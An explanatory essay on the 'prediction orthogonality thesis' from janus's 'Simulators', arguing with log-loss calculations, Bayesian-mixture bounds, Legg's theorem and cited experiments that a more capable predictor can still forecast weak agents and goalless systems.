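# Can a more capable predictor still predict weak agents and systems without goals?

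## What does the claim say, and why would anyone doubt it?

A predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what it has seen. Some predictors forecast rain, while the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude predict text. "Simulators", an essay about language models published in September 2022 by a writer using the name janus, claims that any predictor can become more accurate without the things it predicts being more capable. It can still predict people who reason badly and things that have no goals, such as the weather.

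A chess teacher can predict a mistake she would never make herself. When a beginner reaches for a pawn, she knows the beginner will take it and lose the queen, because she has watched many beginners and they tend to see the capture and overlook the reply. A fellow beginner might also guess the move, since he would play it himself, but he would then make the same guess about everyone. The teacher can expect a stronger pupil in the same position to leave the pawn alone.

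### How predictions become text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Developers train the model on a vast body of human writing. At each position, they compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjust the model to reduce the log loss, a penalty that is small when the model gave that token a high probability. The penalty does not measure whether the text is true or well written.

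To generate text from a model's predictions, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. Repeating this produces a rollout, a simulated continuation that can run for pages. If the text so far shows a nervous pupil in an oral exam, the rollout will probably contain more of the pupil's answers. The pupil is then a simulated agent, where "agent" means a system that can usefully be described as pursuing goals. janus called the model a "simulator" and anything that appears in its rollouts a "simulacrum", whether or not it is an agent.

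The information a model receives beforehand determines whose behaviour it predicts. Supplying that information, usually through a prompt, is called conditioning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as inferring which circumstances most likely produced the text it has seen, then predicting what those circumstances would produce next. Three lines of muddled algebra are evidence that their author is confused, so the best prediction is that the fourth line will be muddled too.

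A model that has had only this training is a base model. The chatbots most people use have also gone through post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as a process in which developers take dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. The two kinds of model can behave very differently with much the same knowledge. For example, Marks and colleagues note that a base model, which was trained on both good and bad code, can write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation.

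They also report a small experiment that shows how post-training can disturb prediction. They wrote a message in which a person says a coin will decide between two tasks, and cut it off just before the result. In one version, heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, with different tasks and the sides swapped, it leaned towards whichever result led to the task it prefers as an assistant. The base model from which Anthropic made it typically gave each side about 50%, a sensible forecast for a coin, which has neither goals nor skill. Post-training had shifted the forecast towards the assistant's preferences, even though the assistant wasn't the one speaking. janus was writing about models trained to predict,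 so the claim applies most directly to base models, and we can't assume it fully holds for chatbots.

### The prediction orthogonality thesis

The claim's formal name is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which janus adapted from an older idea in AI theory. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If agents can also be predicted in principle, it follows that a model that aims at prediction can simulate agents with any goals, whether they pursue them expertly or badly. The skill of these agents is "bounded above but not below by the model's power".

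Most of the claim is in the phrase about bounds, which means that a model's power sets an upper limit on how capable an agent it can simulate, but no lower limit. A model too weak to work out what a grandmaster would do cannot produce a convincing grandmaster. A more powerful model can simulate stronger players and still simulate weaker ones, down to those who hardly know the rules. A few lines later, janus writes more informally that "being smarter does not make you unable to predict stupid systems", and that the same is true of things that are not agents, like the weather.

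The thesis has two qualifications that readers often leave out. First, it assumes that training has succeeded, so that the model aims at prediction and has not picked up some other aim along the way, as janus said in a footnote. Second, it is about what a predictor *can* do. It can be true even if a given model portrays a weak student badly, so it is hard to refute and settles less than it may seem to. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces models with this range.

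The training text gives reasons to expect a capable predictor to handle some of the range from weak agents to systems without goals. As janus pointed out, the people who appear in the text seldom act optimally for their own ends, and their goals often conflict. Many tokens don't express anyone's plan, such as the year in a timestamp, which is a fact about the world. Hubinger and colleagues add that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a good predictor of text needs some model of the world around the author as well as of the author. Predicting text therefore involves modeling systems without goals, even when a person typed every word.

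To separate the predictor from what it predicts, janus compared the model to physical law. In this analogy, the trained model corresponds to the laws of physics, the text so far to the initial state, and the rollout to what unfolds from that state. The same laws govern a falling rock and the person who dropped it. If one student passes an exam and another fails, both brains obeyed these laws throughout, so the results reflect the students' knowledge rather than any strength or weakness in the laws.

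The comparison with physics shows well why one rule can produce both clever and stupid things, but it is weaker in other respects. A fully specified physical state determines what happens next, or at least the odds, whereas a page of text leaves open almost everything about the situation that produced it, as janus acknowledged. Unlike physics, a neural network also has limited computing power and can miscalculate, so the thesis needs an upper limit on what the network can predict.

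Later writers have mostly accepted the thesis without treating it as proved. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it "seems basically right", meaning that people can steer predictors towards many different targets, though much of their paper discusses the difficulties of doing so. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls the thesis a hypothesis and retains both of its parts, that the simulated entities may or may not be agents and that they may have objectives different from the model's own.

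### Why the opposite seems natural

For a long time the most impressive AI systems were trained to win. Marks and colleagues recall the networks that started from random settings and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. In these cases the network being trained is also the player, so improving the network improves the play. Someone who learned about AI from such systems would reasonably expect a more capable one to act more capably, and would be surprised to hear that it might play like a child if given the right opening text.

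DeepMind used both kinds of training for AlphaGo, the program it built to play Go against professionals. It first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. At that stage, a better network was one that predicted those moves more accurately, including the mistakes. DeepMind then trained the network further by having it play games against itself and rewarding wins. From then on, a better network was one that won more often, even if it predicted human moves less accurately. The meaning of "better" changed because the training objective changed, not because of the network's size or design.

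A less technical reason for doubt is that many human experts are bad at imagining what beginners do not know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, and Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, measured how it developed as people learned. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each question, the students learned the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other people would know it without having studied it. A separate group of 100 had supplied the true percentages, which averaged 44%. The students went through all the questions three times. By the third round they knew far more of the answers, but their estimates were further off on average, and they were worse at telling the easy questions from the hard ones.

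Learning more can make a person worse at predicting people who know less, which is a reason to test the claim about predictors even if it seems obvious. But the explanation that Tullis and Feder favour limits how far the result applies. On their account, the students got worse because they lost a useful clue, not because they relied too heavily on their own knowledge. Someone meeting a question for the first time can use how hard they found it to judge how hard others will find it. Once every answer comes easily, that clue is gone. The experiment did not replace it, because students got feedback on their trivia answers but never on their estimates.

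A language model may avoid the curse of knowledge because its training text includes a great deal written by novices, and training corrects its errors in predicting them. Its own knowledge could still slip into a portrayal, especially when the prompt gives little detail about the person portrayed.

### Three meanings of "capable"

Much of the doubt comes from the word "capable", which can refer to any of three things that can vary separately. Janus's "power", which the essay doesn't define, is ambiguous in the same way. *Predictive accuracy* is how closely a predictor's probabilities match what happens, regardless of the quality of the behaviour predicted. *Task skill* is how well a system or person does a job, such as winning at chess or answering correctly. The third is the skill of whoever or whatever is being predicted. A model that forecasts a beginner's moves well has high predictive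 accuracy, even though the beginner has little skill. The forecasts alone do not show how well the model would play if someone conditioned it to win.

An early experiment with large language models shows how widely accuracy at prediction and skill at tasks can differ. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a game in which 60 people guessed the next token in passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, then a leading model, was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters (over a thousand times fewer than GPT-3) did better than every human player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each (about five hours' work) stayed around the average.

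Some of the gap probably came from the way software cuts text into tokens, because the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. A second game, designed to estimate the probabilities people assign and not just their top guess, also suggested that the model predicted better than people. Yet researchers at the time rated language models below people at answering questions and writing code. The small model was better than other people at guessing the next word on a web page, even though it could not do most of what the page's writer could do.

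The skill of the model can also differ from the skill of its characters. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model, or simulator, is in one sense far more powerful than any character it produces, because its capacities are at least those of all its characters combined. In another sense it is weaker than any of them, because a character can appear to have beliefs and pursue a plan, while the simulator, on their account, has no goals of its own. Asking how capable "the AI" is without specifying the simulator or a character therefore invites two contradictory answers.

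It also becomes hard to identify the source of a mistake. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have believed this, or may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, and the sentence would be the same either way. Likewise, when a language model gives a wrong answer, the error may belong to the model or to the person it is portraying. Telling which requires other evidence, such as how the model answers when the prompt describes an expert.

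### Does the claim depend on the word "simulator"?

Some people who agreed with much of janus's essay disliked its central word. In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2023) argued that "simulation" suggests one particular world running forward in time, with one particular person in it, and that a language model doesn't provide this. His example is a prompt written like a news story, in which the American senator John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. The OpenAI model he tried seemed to assign about a 90% probability to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. It presumably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers wrote it, or in what year, so its prediction for the next word averages over all these possibilities.

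Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same point with a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object and a person tries to guess it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. A "simulated beginner" is likewise shorthand for a spread of possible beginners, which narrows as the text goes on.

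Greenblatt's other objection, that accurate prediction does not guarantee good rollouts, has more practical weight. For example, we could alter a language model so that it gives a 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real text, and a 100% probability once that token has appeared. On real text, this raises the loss by only −log 0.99 per token. But a rollout of 1,000 tokens will contain the new token with a probability of 0.99996, and after it appears the rollout will contain nothing else. Only a perfect predictor avoids this problem, because its rollouts follow the same distribution as the data. A real model could therefore be very good at forecasting a weak player's next move and still produce, over forty moves, a game that no weak player would play.

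Greenblatt proposed to drop the vocabulary and ask what the model would predict for the next token. In the comments, Evan Hubinger largely agreed, said his own group wrote "predictor" because of such worries, and called the difference terminological. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, also prefers "predictors". Lawrence Chan, another commenter, accepted the main points but defended the older word. He argued that it distinguishes the model from the characters, while talk of prediction tends to make people ask whether the model is itself an agent that wants to predict well.

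The claim about weak agents holds in both janus's terms and Greenblatt's. A powerful simulator, in janus's terms, can run a weak simulacrum. In Greenblatt's terms, a model that has seen a poor player's game so far can assign a high probability to the bad move the player makes next, and a more accurate model can assign it a higher one.

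## Why must a good predictor of a weak agent predict its mistakes?

A predictor that gives a bad move a low probability incurs a high log loss whenever the agent makes that move. The log loss is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome assigned 50%, 2 bits for one assigned 25%, and 0 for one assigned 100%. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if the predictor gave the outcome a probability of zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, likens this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

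Suppose a student gets 60% of the answers right on a long test, and nothing about a question shows whether he will get it right. The predictor gives a probability q that his next answer is right. It loses −log₂ q bits 60% of the time and −log₂(1 − q) bits the other 40%, so its average loss per answer is

L(q) = −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q).

| Forecast that the next answer is right | Average loss per answer (bits) |
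|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 1.12 |
| 95% | 1.77 |
| 99% | 2.67 |

The slope of L is zero only where 0.6/q equals 0.4/(1 − q), which happens at q = 0.6. A forecast of 99% might come from a predictor that knows the subject and assumes the student does too. L is more than twice as high for that forecast as for a forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge.

The same holds for any number of outcomes. If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the predictor states qᵢ, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible by Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. For our student, the 99% forecast adds about 1.70 bits to the average loss per answer.

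Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes. They trace the idea back at least to 1952. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a student answers correctly 60% of the time, and the predictor gives a right answer probability q. If its score were the probability it gave to the actual outcome, it would average 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 100%. Training a network on that score would push it to overstate how often the student is right.

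To reach the lowest possible average log loss, a text model must give the right probabilities for weak authors as well as strong ones. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove that the average loss under such a rule is lowest only if the forecast matches the true probabilities in every context, except perhaps for a set of contexts with probability zero. Excellent forecasts for experts cannot make up for poor ones for beginners, because correcting the forecasts for beginners would lower the average further. The exception matters in practice because situations that never occur in the training data do not affect the training loss. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, so "more accurate" is exact only once we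 choose a score.

Even a perfect predictor has a higher loss on some people than on others. The lowest possible loss is 0.97 bits per answer for a student who is right 60% of the time, and 0.29 for one who is right 95% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of events without allowing for how predictable the events are. A model with a higher loss on beginners' text than on experts' text may be predicting both as well as possible.

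### Which mistakes, and when

A predictor that knows how often the student errs can do better by also learning which topics he finds hardest. Suppose half the test is on whole numbers, where he gets 90% right, and half is on fractions, where he gets 30% right. He still scores 60% overall, but a predictor that separates the two topics lowers its average loss from 0.97 bits to 0.68.

It also matters which wrong answer the student gives. The student who is equally likely to slip on any question has a 40% chance of error each time. If each question has four options and the predictor spreads that 40% evenly over the three wrong ones, its loss averages 1.60 bits per answer. But he may always make the same mistake, adding the tops and the bottoms of fractions separately, so that ½ + ⅓ comes out as ⅖. A predictor that can work out which wrong option this method gives brings its loss back down to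 0.97 bits. To do so, it must be able to carry out the student's faulty method and must also know the right answer, to which it gives the other 60%. Greater task skill can therefore improve predictive accuracy even when the person predicted has little skill.

### Inferring ability from context

A prompt seldom states how able its author is, so the predictor has to infer this from what the author has done. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of student, one who answers correctly 60% of the time and one who does so 95% of the time. Before seeing any of a student's answers, the best estimate of the chance that the first is correct is 77.5%, the average of the two.

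Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds that the student is the weaker one by the ratio of each answer's probabilities under the two hypotheses. A wrong answer has probability 0.40 for the weaker student and 0.05 for the stronger, so each error multiplies the odds by 8. Each right answer multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. After three errors in five answers, the odds are 8³ × (0.60/0.95)², or about 204 to 1. The predicted chance that the next answer is right is an average weighted by these odds, (204 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.95)/205, or about 60%.

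If all five answers had been right, the odds would have favoured the stronger student by about 10 to 1, and the next forecast would have been about 92%. The predictor knows the same amount about the subject in both cases, so the forecasts differ only because the evidence about the student does.

Real students come in more than two kinds. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) covers a case Laplace studied, in which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. After s successes in n attempts, the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With two right answers in five, Laplace's rule gives 3/7, or about 43%. That is well below 60% because the rule, unlike the predictor with two hypotheses, allows for students who are right less than 60% of the time.

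### What it costs to include a weak agent

There is a simple proof that an ideal predictor with many clever hypotheses still has room for stupid ones.

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages over a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gives a probability P_h(x) to every possible text x and has a weight w_h, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture gives the text the probability

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

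Forecasting one token at a time from M gives the same result as updating the weights by Bayes' rule, as in the example of the two students. The token losses add up to −log₂ M(x) because the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least w_hP_h(x) for every hypothesis on the list. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

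−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P_h(x) + log₂(1/w_h).

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the text. The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that used hypothesis h from the start. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w_h) bits.

If h describes a weak student and has a weight of 1/1000, the limit is log₂ 1000, or just under 10 bits. This limit is the same for ten answers as for ten million, and it holds for each individual text as well as on average. Adding other hypotheses, however many or sophisticated, doesn't change the limit as long as h keeps its weight. If adding them halved h's weight, the limit would rise by one bit.

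Most of these bits come from the first few answers. Suppose the remaining 999/1000 of the weight is on the student who is right 95% of the time, and the real student is the weak one. Each answer shifts the odds towards the weak student by 0.80 bits on average, so it takes about a dozen answers to overcome the initial odds of 999 to 1. Until then, the forecasts stay closer to 95% than to 60%. A short rollout with no earlier answers in its context would almost always portray a strong student, even though the mixture is working correctly.

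Removing the weak hypothesis would reduce the loss by at most 0.0014 bits over a strong student's whole test, however long, but would increase it by 0.80 bits on every answer from a weak student. Hutter notes that any predictor with a smaller loss than the mixture under one hypothesis must have a larger loss under another.

When ability varies continuously, no single success rate has its own weight, so the limit on the excess depends on the length of the text. Hutter's bound for one unknown quantity, such as the student's success rate, grows with half the logarithm of the length, which adds one bit each time the text becomes four times as long. If the student is right 60% of the time, a predictor using Laplace's rule has a total excess over 1,000 answers that averages less than 5 bits. This is on top of about 971 bits that no predictor could avoid without knowing more about the questions.

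### Where the guarantee stops

The bound covers only agents that the hypotheses describe. Suppose the student is right 30% of the time, but the predictor has only the 60% and 95% hypotheses. The weight will move to the 60% hypothesis because it fits the answers better, and the forecast will settle at 60%. The predictor will then lose about 0.27 bits per answer compared with a forecast of 30%, however many answers it sees.

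A hypothesis with a tiny weight is hardly better than a missing one. If the weak student's weight were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound would allow an excess of 1,000 bits. At 0.80 bits per answer, the predictor could overestimate him for about 1,250 answers before the evidence corrected it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a related bound for networks that learn a task from examples in the prompt. One term is the logarithm of 1 over the prior weight of some task on the list, divided by the length of the context, and another measures how far that task is from the real one. Rare tasks therefore need longer contexts. The paper also found that networks identify a task far from the typical ones better if the training data have heavier tails, meaning that extreme tasks appear more often. By the same reasoning, a model would recognise a very poor chess player sooner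 if its training data included a fair number of very poor players.

The context must also distinguish the weak agent from the others. The bound limits total loss but does not guarantee that any single forecast fits the person in question. On the first question of the test, the best forecast for an unknown student was 77.5%, which is wrong for both strong and weak students. If a strong and a weak student would write the same first page, no predictor can tell from that page which of them will fail on the second.

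### How closely do neural networks resemble mixtures?

Training pushes a language model toward the forecasts of a mixture, even though the model contains no explicit list of students with a weight beside each. When text comes from many sources, the true probability of the next token is an average over the sources that might have produced the text so far. Log loss is lowest at the true probabilities, so a network that reached the lowest possible loss would make the same forecasts as the mixture, whatever its internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this amortized Bayesian inference. Running the network once approximates the answer that Bayes' rule would give, which depends on the assumptions built into the mix of training data.

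Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested this on problems with a known best answer. They trained several kinds of network, in three sizes each, on sequences of two symbols. Each sequence came from a randomly chosen source in which the odds of the next symbol depended on the few before it. For such sources, a program can compute the best possible forecasts, those of the ideal mixture, exactly. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the same length as in training, larger networks of every kind had less excess loss. The largest Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the ideal mixture. The sources had no goals or skills, so this is a small, clean example of more capable networks predicting mindless systems better.

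The match did not extend to longer sequences. At 1,024 symbols the Transformers did badly, while LSTMs, an older network design, did best. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the Transformers' position encoding may be responsible, since their training included no positions beyond the 256th. A true mixture keeps its guarantee at any length, but a network trained to imitate one may not. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal mixture over all computable hypotheses. Their proof that training leads to the ideal predictor assumes that the network can represent it and that training finds it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

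A network can also end up resembling a different mixture from the one we want. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small Transformers on draws from urns, each holding several types of ball in its own proportions. They compared the networks' forecasts with those of two ideal predictors, a memorizing one that averages over only the urns that appeared in training and a generalizing one that allows for every possible urn, which extends Laplace's rule to several types of ball.

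With many different urns, the networks behaved like the generalizing predictor. With a moderate number, they began that way but moved towards the memorizing predictor during training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which memorizing fits the training data better but requires a more complicated solution. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' forecasts almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

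For a kind of weak student that never appeared in training, a memorizing network would base its predictions on the most similar students in its training data, whereas a generalizing network would use the student's own record. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, so extra capacity could make forecasts worse for people unlike anyone in the data. More varied training data delays memorization, and their formula implies that with enough different urns, the switch to memorizing might take practically forever. Human writing is far more varied than a set of urns, which is encouraging, but the experiments did not test data that varied.

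Partly trained networks may use even cruder methods. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one. During training, the loss levelled off near the losses of several simpler predictors, including some that only counted how often each symbol occurred.

### Coin flips and film ratings

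*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with full language models of up to about 12 billion parameters, testing what probability they gave to a coin landing heads. Every model was biased towards heads before it was shown any flips. When the prompt stated a different probability of heads, the base models' estimates mostly stayed at about 60% to 80%. Listing actual flips worked much better. Three flips improved the estimates markedly, though even 100 did not bring them all the way to the right probability. For base models like these, a few samples of a weak student's work might therefore improve predictions more than a sentence stating that the student is weak.

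Gupta and colleagues also compared the models with a Bayesian predictor that gradually discounts older flips. The version that best fit the base model Llama 3.1 8B multiplied the weight of past evidence by 0.88 at each new flip, so its forecast rests on the equivalent of about eight flips, however many it has seen. A predictor with such a short memory would keep revising its estimate of a student who never changed. It would lose a little each time, so its total excess loss would have no fixed limit. The test exaggerates the problem, however, because the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through the sequence, and discounting old evidence is sensible when the source may change.

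Across a family of base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference to how well they used the flips, and the largest was somewhat worse overall. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result with seven post-trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones separated coins with different biases more clearly, but their forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 100% while the exact Bayesian forecast stayed moderate. A model that made the same error with our student would predict, after three errors in five answers, that he gets nearly everything wrong.

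A second task in *BayesBench* comes closer to predicting a person. The models saw up to 50 film ratings from one of four types of viewer, inferred the type, and forecast how the viewer would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating forecasts did not reliably improve. A model may therefore recognise a type of person without making full use of this in its forecast. Samanta and colleagues expected the models to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian predictor, because the prompt gave them only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian predictor had the full probabilities.

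These results are evidence against the idea that a language model is a ready-made Bayesian mixture, but weaker evidence against the claim about capable predictors in general. The models were small by 2026 standards, and those in *BayesBench* had also gone through post-training. The coin experiment by Marks and colleagues showed that post-training can move a forecast away from what the evidence supports.

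### When capacity runs short

Training minimises the average loss over all the text, so a rare kind of author has little influence on it. If one student in 1,000 is right 60% of the time and the others 95%, a network that hasn't learned to recognise the weak students would lose an extra 0.80 bits on each of their answers, but only 0.0008 bits per answer averaged over all students. A network with spare capacity could still learn to make this small improvement, but one without it will do better to use its capacity for something more common.

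Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* how abrupt the result can be. They trained language models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people, whose birthplaces, employers and other details were random. When biographies made up a fifth of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Once their share passed about 30%, the model's accuracy began to climb.

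Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes where it reduces the average loss most, so when biographies make up less than a certain share of the data, the model never learns them, because the capacity reduces the loss more elsewhere. A Bayesian mixture has no such threshold. If the true hypothesis is a rare one with prior weight w, the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits in total compared with a predictor that used that hypothesis from the start. A finite network can in effect give a rare source a weight of zero, and further training on the same mixture may not change this.

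The threshold fell as the models grew. At a fixed share of biographies, small models learned almost none, while those above a critical size learned most of them. Extra capacity therefore lets a network predict rarer sources as well as more difficult ones, and the rarer sources can include unusual kinds of incompetence. The biographies are also especially hard to learn because each consists of arbitrary facts that the model has to store one by one. Many beginners' mistakes follow a pattern, such as adding two fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators. A network can learn such a pattern once and apply it to every student who makes the mistake.

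## What does limit a predictor from above?

No predictor that runs on a computer can learn to predict everything, even with unlimited data, memory and computing time. The proof compares the predictor's complexity with the complexity of what it has to predict.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write it as

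K(x) = min {length(p) : U(p) = x},

where U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program p. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a high one. There are too few short programs to go round, so the shortest way to print the results is usually to list them. The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language will run in another once we add an interpreter. Someone could still cheat by designing a language with a favourite string built in. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such languages as unnatural, and admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

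In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal predictor, a mixture over all computable hypotheses. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to approximate this mixture. It gives hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit of complexity K(h) halves the weight. By the dominance bound, the ideal predictor therefore incurs at most 5,000 bits of extra loss when predicting a weak student whose full description takes 5,000 bits.

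No computer can run this predictor. The mixture has infinitely many terms, and no general method can detect which programs will run forever without printing anything further. A computer can approach the right probabilities from below, but it cannot compute how close it is.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple predictor that does run on a computer could be nearly as general. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor guesses each symbol from the ones before it, and it counts as having learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

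A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however long and irregular its beginning. It gets many of the early symbols wrong but makes no mistakes once the unbroken run of 0s begins. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, even if the block is the result of a million coin flips.

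For every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence that defeats it is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. The program that generates such a sequence consists of the predictor's own program and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of the predictor and c is a constant that is the same for all predictors.

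Now suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits, a class that Legg calls Cₙ. It cannot learn the sequence built from its own reversed guesses, so that sequence must lie outside Cₙ and have a complexity above n. We also know that the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. It follows that

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn everything up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more.

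Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits is enough, which for n = 1,000 is about 1,020 bits plus a constant. It runs every program of up to n bits side by side, discards those whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, and predicts the next symbol printed by one that remains. Most of its length encodes a single number, the count of these programs that will keep printing forever. Without that number, it could not tell when to stop waiting for programs that have stalled.

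Any sequence with a complexity of at most n also has a complexity of at most n + 1, so a predictor that can learn all of Cₙ₊₁ can also learn all of Cₙ. This gives an exact sense to janus's phrase "bounded above but not below". Learning a higher class takes a more complex predictor, and any predictor that can learn it can also learn every class below it. The part about lower classes is true by definition, so it is no evidence that a trained network will still predict simple things well as it grows. The theorem also doesn't imply that a complex predictor is a good one, since a program can be long because it contains useless code.

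Legg's predictors make definite guesses, but the limit also applies to predictors that give probabilities. We can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. That probability is never much above one half, so the predictor loses about 1 bit or more on each symbol, which is no better than if it gave both symbols equal probability. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because no program can run it, so no program can use its forecasts to build such a sequence.

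The assumption of unlimited computation matters more. Legg proves that one fixed, short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute once n is large enough. That covers practically anything a real machine could produce, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones that hardly anything could compute. But the short program tries all programs up to a length that grows with the sequence, and it might need 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the 101st symbol. A real predictor will run out of time or data long before Legg's limit applies to it.

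### Complexity is not skill

Legg's n measures program length rather than ability, so even a perfect player can have a low n. A program for perfect noughts and crosses is only a few lines long. It needs the rules and an instruction to search every continuation for one that doesn't lose, and there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares.

A child who plays badly can be much harder to describe than a perfect player. The game has 4,520 unfinished positions. If the child has a fixed favourite move in each, and the favourites follow no pattern, listing them takes about 7,800 bits. Real children are more regular than that, but each habit, such as overlooking diagonals, lengthens the description. A child who picks squares at random is simpler to describe than the perfect player, because the best forecast gives every empty square the same probability.

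*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and other board games to a superhuman level. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method are short to describe, while the finished network takes up megabytes. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the short description, because running the method would recreate the network, even though this would take thousands of hours on specialised chips. By this measure, a superhuman player can be simpler than a large collection of beginners' games.

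Legg's theorem therefore does not prove janus's claim that a predictor's power limits the skill of the agents it can simulate. Limits on computation are a better argument for the claim, because a model that cannot find a grandmaster's moves in the time available will produce weaker moves.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Predicting a text can also take far more computation than writing it did. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of text in which a hash appears before its input. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and a good one is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who knows no mathematics can make up a password, paste it into a hashing program, and publish the hash followed by the password. A model that reads from left to right gets the hash first, so it can predict the password only by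 reversing the hash function.

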